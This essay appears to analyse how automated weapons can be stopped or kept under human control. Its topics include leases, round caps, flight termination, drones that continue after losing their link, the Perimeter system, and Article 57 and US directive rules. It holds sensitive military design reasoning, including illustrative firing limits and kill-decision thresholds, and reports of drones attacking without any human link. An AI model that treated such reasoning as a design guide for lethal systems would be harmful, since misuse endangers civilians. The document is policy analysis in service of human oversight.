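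A lease also protects only against failures that interrupt its renewals. If a console sends renewals whenever it has power, the weapon will stop when the link breaks but not when the operator leaves the room. The console should send renewals only while a person actively permits them, such as by holding a grip.

### Mines and torpedoes that become harmless

The 1907 Hague convention on submarine mines applies a similar idea. It forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their target.

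The one-hour rule sets a time limit that starts when control ends and that nobody can then extend. The other two rules depend on an event that the weapon has to detect. A mine can detect mechanically when its cable goes slack. A torpedo may have no direct way to detect a miss, but its designers can make it sink at the end of its run.

The convention had large gaps. Countries without suitable mines only had to convert their stocks as soon as possible, and the rules applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, an article on the convention's history, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since, and that it leaves out modern mines that detect ships without touching them. The article also concludes that the convention influenced customary law on sea mines, so it may still have done some good.

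The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) requires that no more than 10 percent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it, so that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of a part that the mine needs, such as a battery.

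If an army scatters 10,000 of these mines, up to 1,000 can legally remain after 30 days and up to 10 can still work after 120. If the first mechanism fails as often as the rules allow, the back-up has to disable 99 percent of the mines that remain. A battery makes a suitable back-up because it runs down by itself, whereas a self-destruct charge needs a working timer and detonator.

The figures are design requirements, not battlefield results, and a mine that meets them can still kill people throughout the first month. The protocol also exempts hand-laid anti-personnel mines from the figures inside a marked, guarded and fenced area, and requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to have a self-destruct or similar mechanism only "to the extent feasible". It took effect in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on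 the Use of Mines*. Compulsory deactivation has since reappeared in proposed rules for autonomous weapons.

### Rockets that end their own flight

The mines relied on timers because nobody could send them a signal, but engineers have also automated rocket launch safety, where a person could send one. Officers at Cape Canaveral used to watch each launch from a console. If the rocket went the wrong way, "they would actually turn a key and destroy the rocket", Colonel Pat Youngson said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Automating Launch Safety Is Helping the Space Force Speed Up the Tempo*.

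A computer on the rocket can now do this by comparing the flight with rules that engineers loaded before launch. Patrick Space Force Base's *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space* dates the system's first flight from the Florida range to 19 February 2017, on a SpaceX Falcon 9. According to Defense Daily, a 2019 memorandum required companies using the main US military ranges to switch to automatic systems by 1 October 2025. A separate Defense Daily report said the ranges planned to support the older method for existing test programmes only until October 2030.

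Vandenberg Space Force Base's *New automated system ensures launch safety* explains that on rockets with the automatic system, the officer no longer performs this task and the ground transmitters can't end the flight. The base's chief of safety said the level of safety was the same. A radio failure can no longer prevent the rocket's destruction, but nobody can destroy a rocket that is within its programmed limits, even for a good reason.

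Rocket engineers can define the danger in advance. The rocket has to stay within a corridor, and its position and speed show whether it will, so the computer doesn't have to recognise anything. Flight termination is therefore a good precedent for an automatic limit on where a weapon can go, but a poor one for trusting a computer to decide whether an aircraft is hostile. Wrongly stopping a defensive gun could also lead to the loss of a ship, whereas wrongly ending a launch destroys a rocket.

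### Limits that need no message

An ammunition limit is probably the most dependable hard limit, since a gun can't fire rounds that nobody has loaded. Loading 300 rounds instead of 1,550 would cap the overrun at 300 whatever the software did, but the crew might have to reload during an attack. A counter that cuts off the ammunition feed can apply the same cap to each approval and leave the remaining rounds loaded for later, but it has to work independently of the computer that aims the gun.

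A limit on the number of engagements depends on software to count them. If the radar loses a missile and finds it again, the computer may count two engagements and stop too soon. It may also count all the firing as one engagement if the gun follows a falling target down towards another ship, as the El Paso's gun reportedly did in 1989.

Area limits rely on the weapon's position or direction. Metal stops can keep a gun from turning too far and need no power or software, though mechanical parts can also break, as the inquiry into the Lohatla accident found. A drone has to calculate where it is, and false navigation signals may make that calculation wrong. Even so, halving the radius of a search cuts its area by three-quarters, and probably cuts the number of wrong objects within it by about as much. Similarly, limiting Harpy to 30 minutes in the air instead of two and a half hours would leave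 a fifth as much time for the situation to change.

An accident at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, shows why such limits are useful. On 1 August 2012, Knight began using new software that its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, customers' orders now activated an old program. This program no longer registered when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, Knight made some four million trades while trying to fill 212 orders, and it eventually lost more than $460 million.

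Knight's staff could see that something was wrong but didn't know what. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then began making the same mistake. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that the account receiving the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but that Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders.

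Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. That averages about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic cut-off at $2 million would probably have stopped the orders within seconds, without anyone having to understand the fault first.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers to do something similar for a whole market. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, and they did this four times in March 2020. But a cap has to measure the thing that is going wrong. Market-wide breakers did not stop Knight's error because it moved the prices of particular shares, while the index fell by only about 0.3 percent that day.

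People also react to limits they know about. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016 and suspended them within the first week of trading, partly because investors seemed to rush to sell before the next halt. An enemy who learned that a gun stops after four targets could send four cheap drones ahead of a missile.

### A gun with a gate, a lease and a cap

Suppose a ship has a gun like Phalanx, and its crew wants it to fire automatically at missiles but doesn't want one mistake to empty the magazine. A design could combine a dead-man switch, expiring permission and hard limits. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

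Human confirmation has to come before any missile is close. An officer checks that a 60-degree sector contains no friendly aircraft or ships, then approves automatic fire there for 60 seconds. The computer can cancel the approval, but only the officer can renew it.

While the approval lasts, an operator holds a grip in its middle position. This renews a two-second lease every 0.4 seconds, and releasing the grip also sends an immediate stop command. If the clock allowance is 0.02 seconds and the gun takes half a second to stop, firing ends within 2.52 seconds of the last renewal, during which the gun fires at most 189 rounds. False lapses should be very rare over a cable. Even if the cable lost 1 percent of messages, a false lapse would occur less than once in a century of continuous use, provided the losses were independent.

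Each approval allows at most 300 rounds, or four seconds of fire. The gun could fire up to 38 more rounds while stopping, so the counter has to cut it off after 262. The counter and the lease timer both act directly on the firing mechanism, because a fault in the targeting computer could otherwise disable them.

The table shows the maximum number of rounds the gun could fire at a wrong target if it fires continuously and has its full allowance left.

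| What happens | What ends the firing | Most rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Link fails as firing begins | Lease lapses | 189 |
| Operator notices and lets go | Stop command | 255 |
| Operator lets go, but the link has just failed | Round counter | 300 |
| Operator collapses onto the grip | Round counter | 300 |
| Nobody notices the mistake | Round counter | 300 |
| Same mistake without any of these protections | Empty magazine | 1,550 |

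The figure of 255 assumes a total delay of 3.4 seconds, since the command travels by cable rather than satellite. If the link fails just after the last renewal, the lease alone would allow about 406 rounds, but the counter stops the gun first. The cap is the main limit on a gun this fast, while the lease would usually matter more on a drone that fires one missile every few minutes.

In a heavy attack, the cap can stop the gun while missiles are still approaching. Once the gun has fired 300 rounds, the officer has to approve another 300 before it can continue. His approval is fresh confirmation if he looks at the current picture, but he may need nine seconds when the next missile is only five seconds away. A commander who expects a large raid could set the cap at 900 rounds and accept up to three times as much mistaken fire.

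### What the combination cannot prevent

Neither the lease nor the cap can stop shells already in the air. The limits also apply to each gun separately, so ten guns with the same software fault could fire 3,000 rounds between them.

A crew that misreads the situation can keep renewing permission to fire. The Gettysburg's captain decided to fire at two friendly jets, one after the other, and a cap on each approval would have allowed both shots. A cap for the whole evening might have prevented the second shot, but it might also have left the ship without permission to fire at a real cruise missile.

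The timer and the counter can fail too. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing when needed, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. A shared power supply or a mistake by the same maintenance crew could make a double failure far more likely. Crews can at least test both devices often.

The most serious remaining danger is that the weapon fires at the wrong target while staying within its limits. An airliner may enter the approved sector during the approved minute, and 300 rounds are more than enough to destroy it. Even a limit of two missiles would not have prevented the USS Vincennes from shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, because the ship fired only two.

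## Whether a weapon should stop or continue when contact is lost

A lease or a dead-man switch stops a weapon when signals stop arriving. That makes people safer only if stopping that weapon is less dangerous than letting it continue. A drone sent to attack supply trucks endangers fewer people if it breaks off and returns to base. A missile defence battery that shuts down because its radio has failed may leave a ship's crew or a city exposed to the next missile.

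Engineers distinguish three responses to a failure. A fail-safe system enters a state that limits the harm, as when a train brakes because the driver has let go of the pedal. A fail-operational system, such as an airliner's flight controls, keeps doing its job, usually because it has no harmless way to stop. In a fail-deadly system, the failure itself helps trigger the use of force. The last term comes from nuclear strategy, where a country may want its enemies to believe that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation.

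Wood and colleagues use "fail-safe" for software that lets a drone finish its mission after losing contact with its operator, which reverses the term's usual meaning in engineering. "Fail-operational" would be a better description, because such software protects the mission rather than the people near the target.

Stopping can also do harm. Many small attack drones crash, with their explosives, wherever they are when jamming cuts their link. If an interceptor drone, which attacks other drones in the air, stops its attack when it loses contact, the drone it was chasing may go on to hit a power station or a block of flats. According to *Defender Media shows video of how terminal guidance system works*, Ukraine's forces have made the autonomy of interceptors a priority for 2026.

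### What weapons do when the link fails

A large remotely piloted aircraft that loses contact normally follows a plan its crew loaded before the flight. It may circle at a safe point while the crew tries to reconnect, then fly home if they can't. It can't fire its missiles during this time because only the crew can launch them. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes a smaller drone, made by KrattWorks, that either returns home when jammed or flies on through the jammed area.

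A drone that keeps flying after it loses contact is not necessarily continuing an attack. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system. If the pilot sees interference building up, he can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction. Once the drone has passed through the jamming, he can look for a target.

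A drone already heading for a target when contact is lost may still hit it by holding its course. TWZ's *Automated Terminal Attack Capability Appears To Be Making Its Way* suggests this might explain some early videos of supposedly automated attacks. If the target is a parked car, the hit may look the same as one made with automated terminal guidance. If the car drives off, a drone holding its course hits the empty road, while one with terminal guidance follows the car.

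A weapon that keeps following the car finishes the attack that a person approved, but one that searches for another target starts a new attack. US policy on semi-autonomous weapons makes the same distinction. In practice, software can make the distinction less clear. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Reuters that his guidance system had learned to recognise cars and motorcycles, and would adjust its aim from the point he had marked to a car. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) reports this as a help to the pilot. It does help when there is only one car, but if there are two, the software may be choosing between them.

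### Terminal guidance in Ukraine and Russia

Both sides surround valuable equipment with jammers. According to CSIS, portable Russian jammers cover a radius of about 200 to 300 metres, so a drone loses contact with its pilot just as it nears the target. With terminal guidance, the pilot can lock on to the target from outside the jammed area and let the drone fly the rest of the way without further control.

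The New York Times' *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (2025) describes an attack of this kind on warehouses near the Russian border, where a Ukrainian unit thought an enemy drone team was hiding. After jamming stopped two ordinary drones, the crew sent a Bumblebee, made by a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. They agreed on the building, locked on and released the drone from manual control. It lost its link on the way down but continued and hit an outside wall. Nobody could tell whether the explosion had hurt any Russian soldiers.

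Figures for how much terminal guidance helps come mostly from people who use it or sell it. CSIS, drawing on interviews with Ukrainian officers and companies, reports that it raises the share of successful strikes from about 10 to 20 percent to about 70 to 80 percent. But CSIS also reports that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without terminal guidance. Much of the improvement may therefore come from replacing an average pilot's flying rather than from continuing after the link is lost. Resilience Media gives a more direct measure of link loss, reporting that intense jamming neutralises roughly nine in ten manually flown first-person-view (FPV) drones, which pilots steer by watching video from the drone.

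The technology has spread quickly, though nobody has published a reliable total. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5 percent of the nearly 2 million it acquired that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS report, told Breaking Defense in March 2025 that she thought Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought that year. By the end of 2025, according to the New York Times, the Ukrainian company NORDA Dynamics had supplied front-line units with more than 50,000 guidance modules.

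That is a large number for one supplier, but it doesn't show that Ukraine reached half. The New York Times found that drones under full human control were still far more common in 2025, whereas the Kyiv Independent calls terminal guidance fairly standard on FPV drones. According to Trench Art, large-scale use of terminal guidance began in 2025 on FPV drones and in 2026 on longer-range, fixed-wing drones. An unnamed defence source told Janes in September 2026 that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, which are attack drones with a range of over 200 kilometres. Most of those strikes used AI guidance, according to *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026).

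Russia has the technology too. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), a US research organisation, reported in June that both countries had been developing drones that store an image of a target and home in on it if they lose contact. It added that these drones still needed people to tell targets apart.

A pilot can abort such an attack only while the link works. In a test that a New York Times reporter watched, the pilot of a drone with NORDA's module twice let it dive at a moving car, then took back control at the last moment and steered away. For the VGI-9, CSIS mentions only that a pilot who still has a link can make small adjustments, such as aiming at a tank's thinner armour. Neither source describes any way to abort once the link is lost. NORDA's early modules could guide a drone for its last 400 metres, and by summer 2025 the distance had grown to 2,000. If the drone flies at 20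 metres a second, the longest period in which nobody may be able to intervene has grown from 20 seconds to 100.

### Drones that search without a link

There is much less evidence that anyone has used drones to hunt people without a link. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that ten quadcopters had done so in 2024, in what he called "Terminator Mode". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar. According to AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy said the drones had no connection or video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that human pilots later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the victims were "a couple of soldiers, one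 truck".

The claim comes from one man, who sells drones, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it. Small Wars Journal points out that weapons without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, so even an honest investigator might be unable to establish whom they killed. Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated the trial. The operators chose to do without a link from the start, so the weapon was not reacting to an unexpected loss of contact. But a drone programmed to start a search whenever jamming cut its link would pose the same danger, and the enemy could choose when the search began.

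Other cases fall between completing an attack and searching for a target. In TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*, a Ukrainian expert says that a Russian Lancet drone scans the ground for an object that matches an image in its memory, with no outside control. If the image shows one particular building, the drone is looking for a target that somebody chose. If it shows a type of vehicle, the drone will attack the first match it finds, which may be a vehicle that nobody in Russia knew about.

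Accounts of Ukraine's official position also differ. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of intercepting a target. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Ukrainian ministry described long-range drones that switch from manual to autonomous control for their final approach. Pavlov and Hunder's version, that a human must make any decision to strike, fits the evidence better because it permits a drone to finish an attack alone, though not to choose whom to attack.

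### The argument for stopping

People who think a weapon should stop when it loses contact can argue from these premises: authority to use force depends on current information, losing contact cuts off that information, and using force without authority is worse than missing a target.

The premise about current information is sound, but it supports a time limit on continuing without contact rather than an immediate stop, because information remains usable for some time after a radio fails. A commander who fires an artillery shell relies on information that will be half a minute old when the shell lands, and few people think the authority to attack lapses while the shell is in flight. Contact also protects civilians only if the operator wants to protect them. The Institute for the Study of War notes that live video should help FPV pilots to spare civilians, but Russian pilots have hit clearly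 civilian targets so often that people call the practice a "human safari".

People may also still receive information after contact with the weapon is lost. During the warehouse attack, another drone was filming, and its video showed the Bumblebee hitting the wall. If a family had walked out of the building, somebody might have seen them but could not have turned the Bumblebee aside. The premise is better stated in terms of control, because once the link fails, nothing people learn can affect the weapon. This version is harder to rebut, and it applies even when the operator's information is excellent.

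It is reasonable to claim that unauthorised force is worse than a missed target when the target is a truck, but implausible when it is a missile heading for a ship with 300 people aboard. A defender can avoid choosing between the two by approving automatic fire in advance, so that the approval still holds if contact is lost, but that decision is made with less information than one made at the time.

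### The argument for continuing

The case for continuing is that an enemy shouldn't be able to stop an attack just by switching on a jammer. If a weapon stops whenever it loses contact, the enemy can stop it at will by jamming it, even though the target that a person authorised hasn't changed.

A weapon can lose contact because an enemy cuts the link or because hills block the signal. Jamming by its own side can also interfere. CSIS quotes the commander of Ukraine's drone forces as saying that this frequently happens to Ukraine's drones. A weapon usually can't determine from the loss of contact alone why it happened, and its operators may have been trying to call it off when the link failed.

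"At will" is an exaggeration, since a jammer has to be in the right place and on the right frequency. Some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable, and others can fly through a jammed area and reconnect on the far side. But the exaggeration is small if nine in ten manual drones fail under heavy jamming. A better objection is that the premise also counts against letting a weapon continue, because an enemy that can cut the link at will can also prevent the operator from calling the weapon off. For example, an enemy could let a drone lock on to a launcher, drive the launcher into a village and jam the pilot's attempt to abort.

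That possibility also weakens the claim that the authorised target hasn't changed, because the approval didn't cover the launcher's new surroundings. The software may also start following something else. In NORDA's test, the drone chased a single car in daylight, with no traffic, trees or power lines in the way. The claim is strongest for a fixed target a few seconds away, such as the warehouse, and gets weaker the longer the weapon flies toward something that can move.

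### How likely the target has to be valid

Neither argument settles the matter for every weapon, because each depends on how much harm stopping or continuing would do. A simple comparison shows how. Let p be the probability that the weapon's target is still the one a person approved, rather than something else. Let D be the harm that follows if a valid target survives, H the harm from hitting the wrong thing, and C the expected harm to bystanders, whatever the weapon hits. Stopping has an expected harm of pD. Continuing has an expected harm of (1 - p)H + C. Continuing is therefore better if:

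p > (H + C)/(H + D)

Suppose that letting an enemy gun survive does 10 units of harm, because it will go on shelling a town, and that hitting a civilian vehicle instead does 30. If there are no bystanders, the break-even probability that the target is the gun is 30/40, or 75 percent. If expected harm to bystanders is 4 units, it rises to 85 percent. At 10 units, it reaches 100 percent, so continuing can't be better than stopping, even if the target is certain to be the gun.

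A second drone also raises the threshold. If another could attack the gun ten minutes later, stopping might lose only 5 units rather than 10, and the threshold with no bystanders would be about 86 percent. A higher hit rate doesn't change the threshold, provided misses are harmless, because it increases the benefit and the harm of continuing in the same proportion. The success rates that CSIS reports are a good reason to buy terminal guidance, but they don't help to decide whether a particular attack should continue without contact.

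Time reduces p. Suppose the target is 98 percent likely to be valid when the link fails, and has a 0.2 percent chance of ceasing to be valid in each second after that. The probability after t seconds is then about:

p = 0.98 × e^(-0.002t)

The table shows how long a drone could fly without contact before stopping became the better choice, and how far it would travel in that time at 20 metres a second.

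| Expected harm to bystanders | Break-even probability | Longest time without contact | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 134 seconds | 2,700 metres |
| 4 | 85% | 71 seconds | 1,400 metres |
| 8 | 95% | 16 seconds | 300 metres |
| 10 | 100% | None | None |

With these invented figures, a drone could justifiably cross a 300-metre jammed area even with quite a few bystanders nearby. A drone that locked on from 2,000 metres and immediately lost its link could justifiably continue only if almost nobody was nearby. On a busy street, the target might be ten times as likely to become invalid in each second, which would cut all the times in the table to a tenth. Bystanders can also arrive during the flight, so C may rise while p falls.

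Designers could build such a time limit into the weapon. The pilot would set it when locking on, allowing longer for a gun in an empty field than for a truck near houses. If the drone was still out of contact when the time ran out, it would turn away. It would need somewhere harmless to go, and the pilot would need to estimate how many people are nearby, which is hard to do well through a poor video feed.

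The same formula gives a very different answer for missile defence. If a missile would kill 100 people and a mistaken shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet, continuing is better whenever the object is more than about 2 percent likely to be a missile. If the mistaken shot might instead hit an airliner with 200 people aboard, the threshold rises to 67 percent. A battery that has lost contact with headquarters may also have lost its information about friendly flights, much like the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado. It may have good reason to keep firing at fast ballistic missiles while holding fire on anything that could be an aircraft.

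### Perimeter

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called the Dead Hand, is the extreme case, because silence from the country's leaders was one of the conditions for launching nuclear missiles. It was meant to allow retaliation even if an attack had killed those leaders or cut them off from their forces.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes how the leaders could issue a preliminary command in a crisis. This command did not order a launch, but allowed launch orders to pass through the system. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch if the post confirmed nuclear explosions and established that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. If the post gave the order, special command missiles would fly over the country and transmit it to missile silos, bypassing everyone in between.

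The American specialist Blair (1993) had made the system public three decades earlier in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. He relied on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it, and on US officials who corroborated key details. He reported that in an exercise on 13 November 1984, a radio station near Moscow sent a launch order to a rocket at a test site. The rocket relayed the order in flight to a missile in Kazakhstan, which took off for a target area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

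In both accounts, silence alone was not enough, and the leadership had to activate the system first. The accounts differ on what people at the command post could decide. Blair wrote that a small team was needed only for "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest was automatic. Podvig says it is unknown how much autonomy the operators had. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed a fully automatic mode, which they would have switched on in a crisis after warning the adversary. The idea lacked support, and the system never operated that way. Podvig concludes that somebody in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

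Podvig's conclusion is more convincing because it rests on documents from the time, though Soviet records on these matters are sparse. The 1984 exercise doesn't contradict it, because a successful relay shows that an order could reach a silo without help from local crews, but not that a computer could give the order. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, adds that declassified interviews with former Soviet officials reveal doubts about the system's reliability. None of this establishes how Russia operates Perimeter now.

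Requiring both silence and nuclear explosions makes a false launch much less likely than requiring silence alone, as long as different faults cause the two signals. But a single accidental nuclear explosion near Moscow could produce both. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single explosion, presumably because they would have thought it accidental. If that explosion had killed them, the officers at the reserve post would have had to decide whether to retaliate. If the system had been automatic, no one would have made that decision.

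Still, a serious argument for such a system is that leaders who know retaliation will follow even if they are killed have less reason to launch on the first warning, which may be false. Podvig writes that Soviet procedures let Soviet leaders wait for confirmation of an attack. The benefit comes almost entirely before a war. Once the explosions have happened, a launch saves few of the lives the system was supposed to protect. The system can deter an attack only if the adversary knows it exists, but the Soviet Union made no attempt to explain its procedures to the United States.

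According to Blair, from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s the United States handled the same problem by giving military commanders authority to retaliate if they lost communication with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Unlike an automatic device, a commander could try another radio or ask whether a single explosion might have been an accident. But a commander who had seen signs of a nuclear attack might also take the silence as proof that the leaders were dead.

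## What law and policy require about stopping an attack

Nuclear planners decided in advance what to do if their leaders went silent. For conventional weapons, law partly determines whether an attack may continue after a link fails or a mistake is discovered. The main treaty rule dates from 1977. The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and diplomats in Geneva have spent more than a decade discussing international rules.

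Such rules can help keep a weapon safe only if someone can check whether it meets them. A rule that sets a numerical limit, such as a maximum delay or number of targets, is the easiest to check. A duty to build in some means of stopping is also fairly easy to check, though it may not specify how fast the weapon has to stop. If a rule states only an aim, such as adequate human control, two engineers can examine the same weapon and disagree about whether it complies.

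### The duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, lists the precautions that armed forces must take to protect civilians. Paragraph 2(b) requires them to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, as a hospital does, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Protocol counts defensive fire as an attack, so the duty covers a ship's defensive gun as well as a drone.

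The American crew that steered a bomb away from an apparent church in Kosovo did roughly what Article 57 requires. They could do this because somebody was watching the picture and could still control the bomb. The article doesn't specify whether an army has to provide that monitoring and control.

The article also sets no time limit. Suppose an abort command takes 4 seconds to reach a missile, which then needs 3 seconds to turn away. An operator who sees a family beside the target less than 7 seconds before impact can't cancel the attack. The article doesn't establish whether that cut-off is acceptable.

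Article 57 protects civilians, not an army's own troops, so it had little bearing on the eight accidents described earlier, which all involved fire at friendly forces. A good stop command would help protect both groups.

Several countries that use automatic weapons are not parties to the Protocol, including Israel, Türkiye and the United States, which signed it but never ratified it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, considers a similar duty binding on every country as customary law. In its 2005 study of that law, the ICRC describes the duty as doing everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. This wording is slightly weaker than the treaty's, because an operator without an abort link could argue that stopping wasn't feasible.

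### Whether an army has to keep the ability to stop

On one reading, the duty binds only people who learn of the problem and can do something about it. The treaty's wording supports this, since the duty begins only when the problem "becomes apparent". When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared its understanding that the duty extends only to those with the authority and the practical possibility to cancel or suspend the attack. If this reading is right, a commander who makes proper checks and then launches a weapon that nobody can recall doesn't breach this duty when a school bus later stops beside the target.

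Others think that armed forces must keep the ability to notice a problem and stop the attack. Otherwise, an army could reduce its legal duties by removing the cameras and radios from its weapons. They can also cite the first paragraph of Article 57, which requires constant care to spare civilians during military operations, because it is hard to take such care with a weapon that nobody can influence.

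In the week of 31 August 2026, governments in Geneva debated an Irish proposal that people should "retain the capacity" to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). Singapore objected that this seemed to require constant human control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Its delegate argued that such control would also be impossible in air defence because threats arrive within seconds.

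Norway's delegate replied that the proposal didn't require constant control, but that if the law requires a judgement at some point, somebody has to be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Norway also objected to draft wording that seemed to treat a decision before activation as enough, because the duty of constant care under Article 57 requires people to reassess an attack as circumstances change.

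Singapore's example is a good reason not to require that a person can interrupt every interception, but a weaker reason not to require that the crew can switch the system off before the next one. Norway, however, assumes in its reply that the law requires a judgement after activation, which the other side denies. If the duty begins only when somebody learns of the problem, it may never begin for a weapon that nobody is watching.

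Pakistan's delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. A commander can be careful and still launch a weapon that nobody can stop. Israel's delegate argued that people can exercise judgement earlier, through the weapon's design, its operating limits, the mission plan and the decision to activate it. Earlier judgement is sometimes an adequate substitute for being able to stop the weapon after launch. If a munition can search only an empty stretch of desert for ten minutes, an abort link would add little protection for civilians. Over a town, however, limits set before launch can't account for a bus that arrives afterwards.

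Neither reading works well in its extreme form. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, and few lawyers think shells are illegal for that reason, so Article 57 can't require every weapon to be stoppable. But paragraph 2(a) requires those who plan an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods. Suppose an army has two loitering munitions that are identical except that only one has a working abort link. If the army sent the one without the link over a town, it would struggle to show that it had taken every feasible precaution.

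On this view, the duty to keep the ability to stop an attack comes from the choice of weapon, and its strength depends on what alternatives are available and how much difference being able to stop would make. A shell may be in the air for half a minute, while a Harpy can search for two and a half hours, which gives a civilian vehicle 300 times as long to arrive. An army would therefore need a much better reason to choose a Harpy without an abort than to fire a shell.

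### The US directive in 2012 and 2023

A national policy can be more specific than a rule that many governments must agree on. The first version of the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required weapons to complete engagements in the time that commanders and operators intended. A weapon that couldn't do so had to terminate the engagement or "seek additional human operator input" before continuing.

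The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) keeps the 2012 rule and adds limits on geographic area and other relevant environmental and operational constraints. The geographic limit matters most for weapons that search. A drone with 20 minutes to find a launcher can fly 33 kilometres at 100 kilometres an hour. The 2012 rule would have let it search anywhere within that time, but the 2023 rule also requires it to stop or ask for human input if it can't finish inside the intended area.

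The revision also replaced "seek" with "obtain". A drone that transmits a request over a jammed link has arguably sought input even if nobody receives the request, but it hasn't obtained input until a person answers. The 2012 version was probably meant to require an answer too, since the weapon had to ask before continuing, but the newer word leaves a manufacturer less room to argue otherwise. This is a confirmation gate for a weapon that has exceeded its limits, which must stop if nobody answers.

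Another change weakened the rule. In 2012, testing, training and procedures were supposed to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way, but in 2023 they only had to provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons would. The later wording is more realistic, because no amount of testing can guarantee that a weapon will always stop, but it doesn't specify how much confidence is sufficient.

The amount of testing depends heavily on the answer. Suppose a weapon fails to stop with probability f each time it should, and that trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

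(1 - f)^n

Engineers need about 300 trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the failure probability f is below 1 in 100, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. They need about 3,000 to be equally confident that f is below 1 in 1,000. A programme that ran 300 trials and one that ran 3,000 could both claim to have met the directive.

The rule also leaves its time and area limits to the commander. If he intends a weapon to search for eight hours, it can do so without breaching the rule. The rule applies when a weapon can't finish within its limits, so it doesn't cover mistakes made within them, such as a gun destroying the wrong aircraft in two seconds. Other parts of the directive deal with such errors in more general terms. For instance, the 2023 version incorporates a principle that people must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour, though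 it doesn't specify how quickly.

Before a new autonomous weapon enters formal development, three senior officials normally have to verify that its design meets the rule on stopping or asking. Both versions waive this check for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, vehicles and bases against sudden or massed attacks. The 2023 version also waives it for supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels, even if the attack is neither sudden nor massed. The added exemption is harder to justify, because a ship with 300 people aboard may have to fire without waiting, while losing an uncrewed boat would mean losing only money and equipment. All the exempt weapons still have to meet the general rule.

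### A lost link under each version

The 2012 version dealt directly with lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as a drone whose pilot selects its targets. Designers had to make sure that if communications were degraded or lost, the weapon did not select and engage a target that an authorised person hadn't already selected. The drone could still finish an attack on a truck the pilot had chosen, but it couldn't look for another target.

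The 2023 version drops this clause. It mentions communications only in its definition of a failure, which includes "communications degradation" and jamming. It requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures in general.

This gap probably has less practical effect than it appears to. A weapon counts as semi-autonomous under the 2023 version only if it is intended to engage targets that an operator has selected. A drone designed to start its own search after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would normally need senior approval. Under the 2012 version, senior officials could also approve weapons that didn't meet the clause. The military could therefore build such a drone under either version, but not through the ordinary approval process.

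The deletion matters more for accidents. The old clause made designers responsible for how a drone behaved when its link failed, whatever they had intended, while the new classification depends on what they intended. If a software fault caused a drone to lock on to a second truck after losing contact, the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, because nobody had intended it to choose targets. The general duty to minimise failures would apply, but an engineer can test compliance with a specific rule about lost links by cutting the link. Jamming is now so common in Ukraine that the specific rule would be more useful than it was in 2012.

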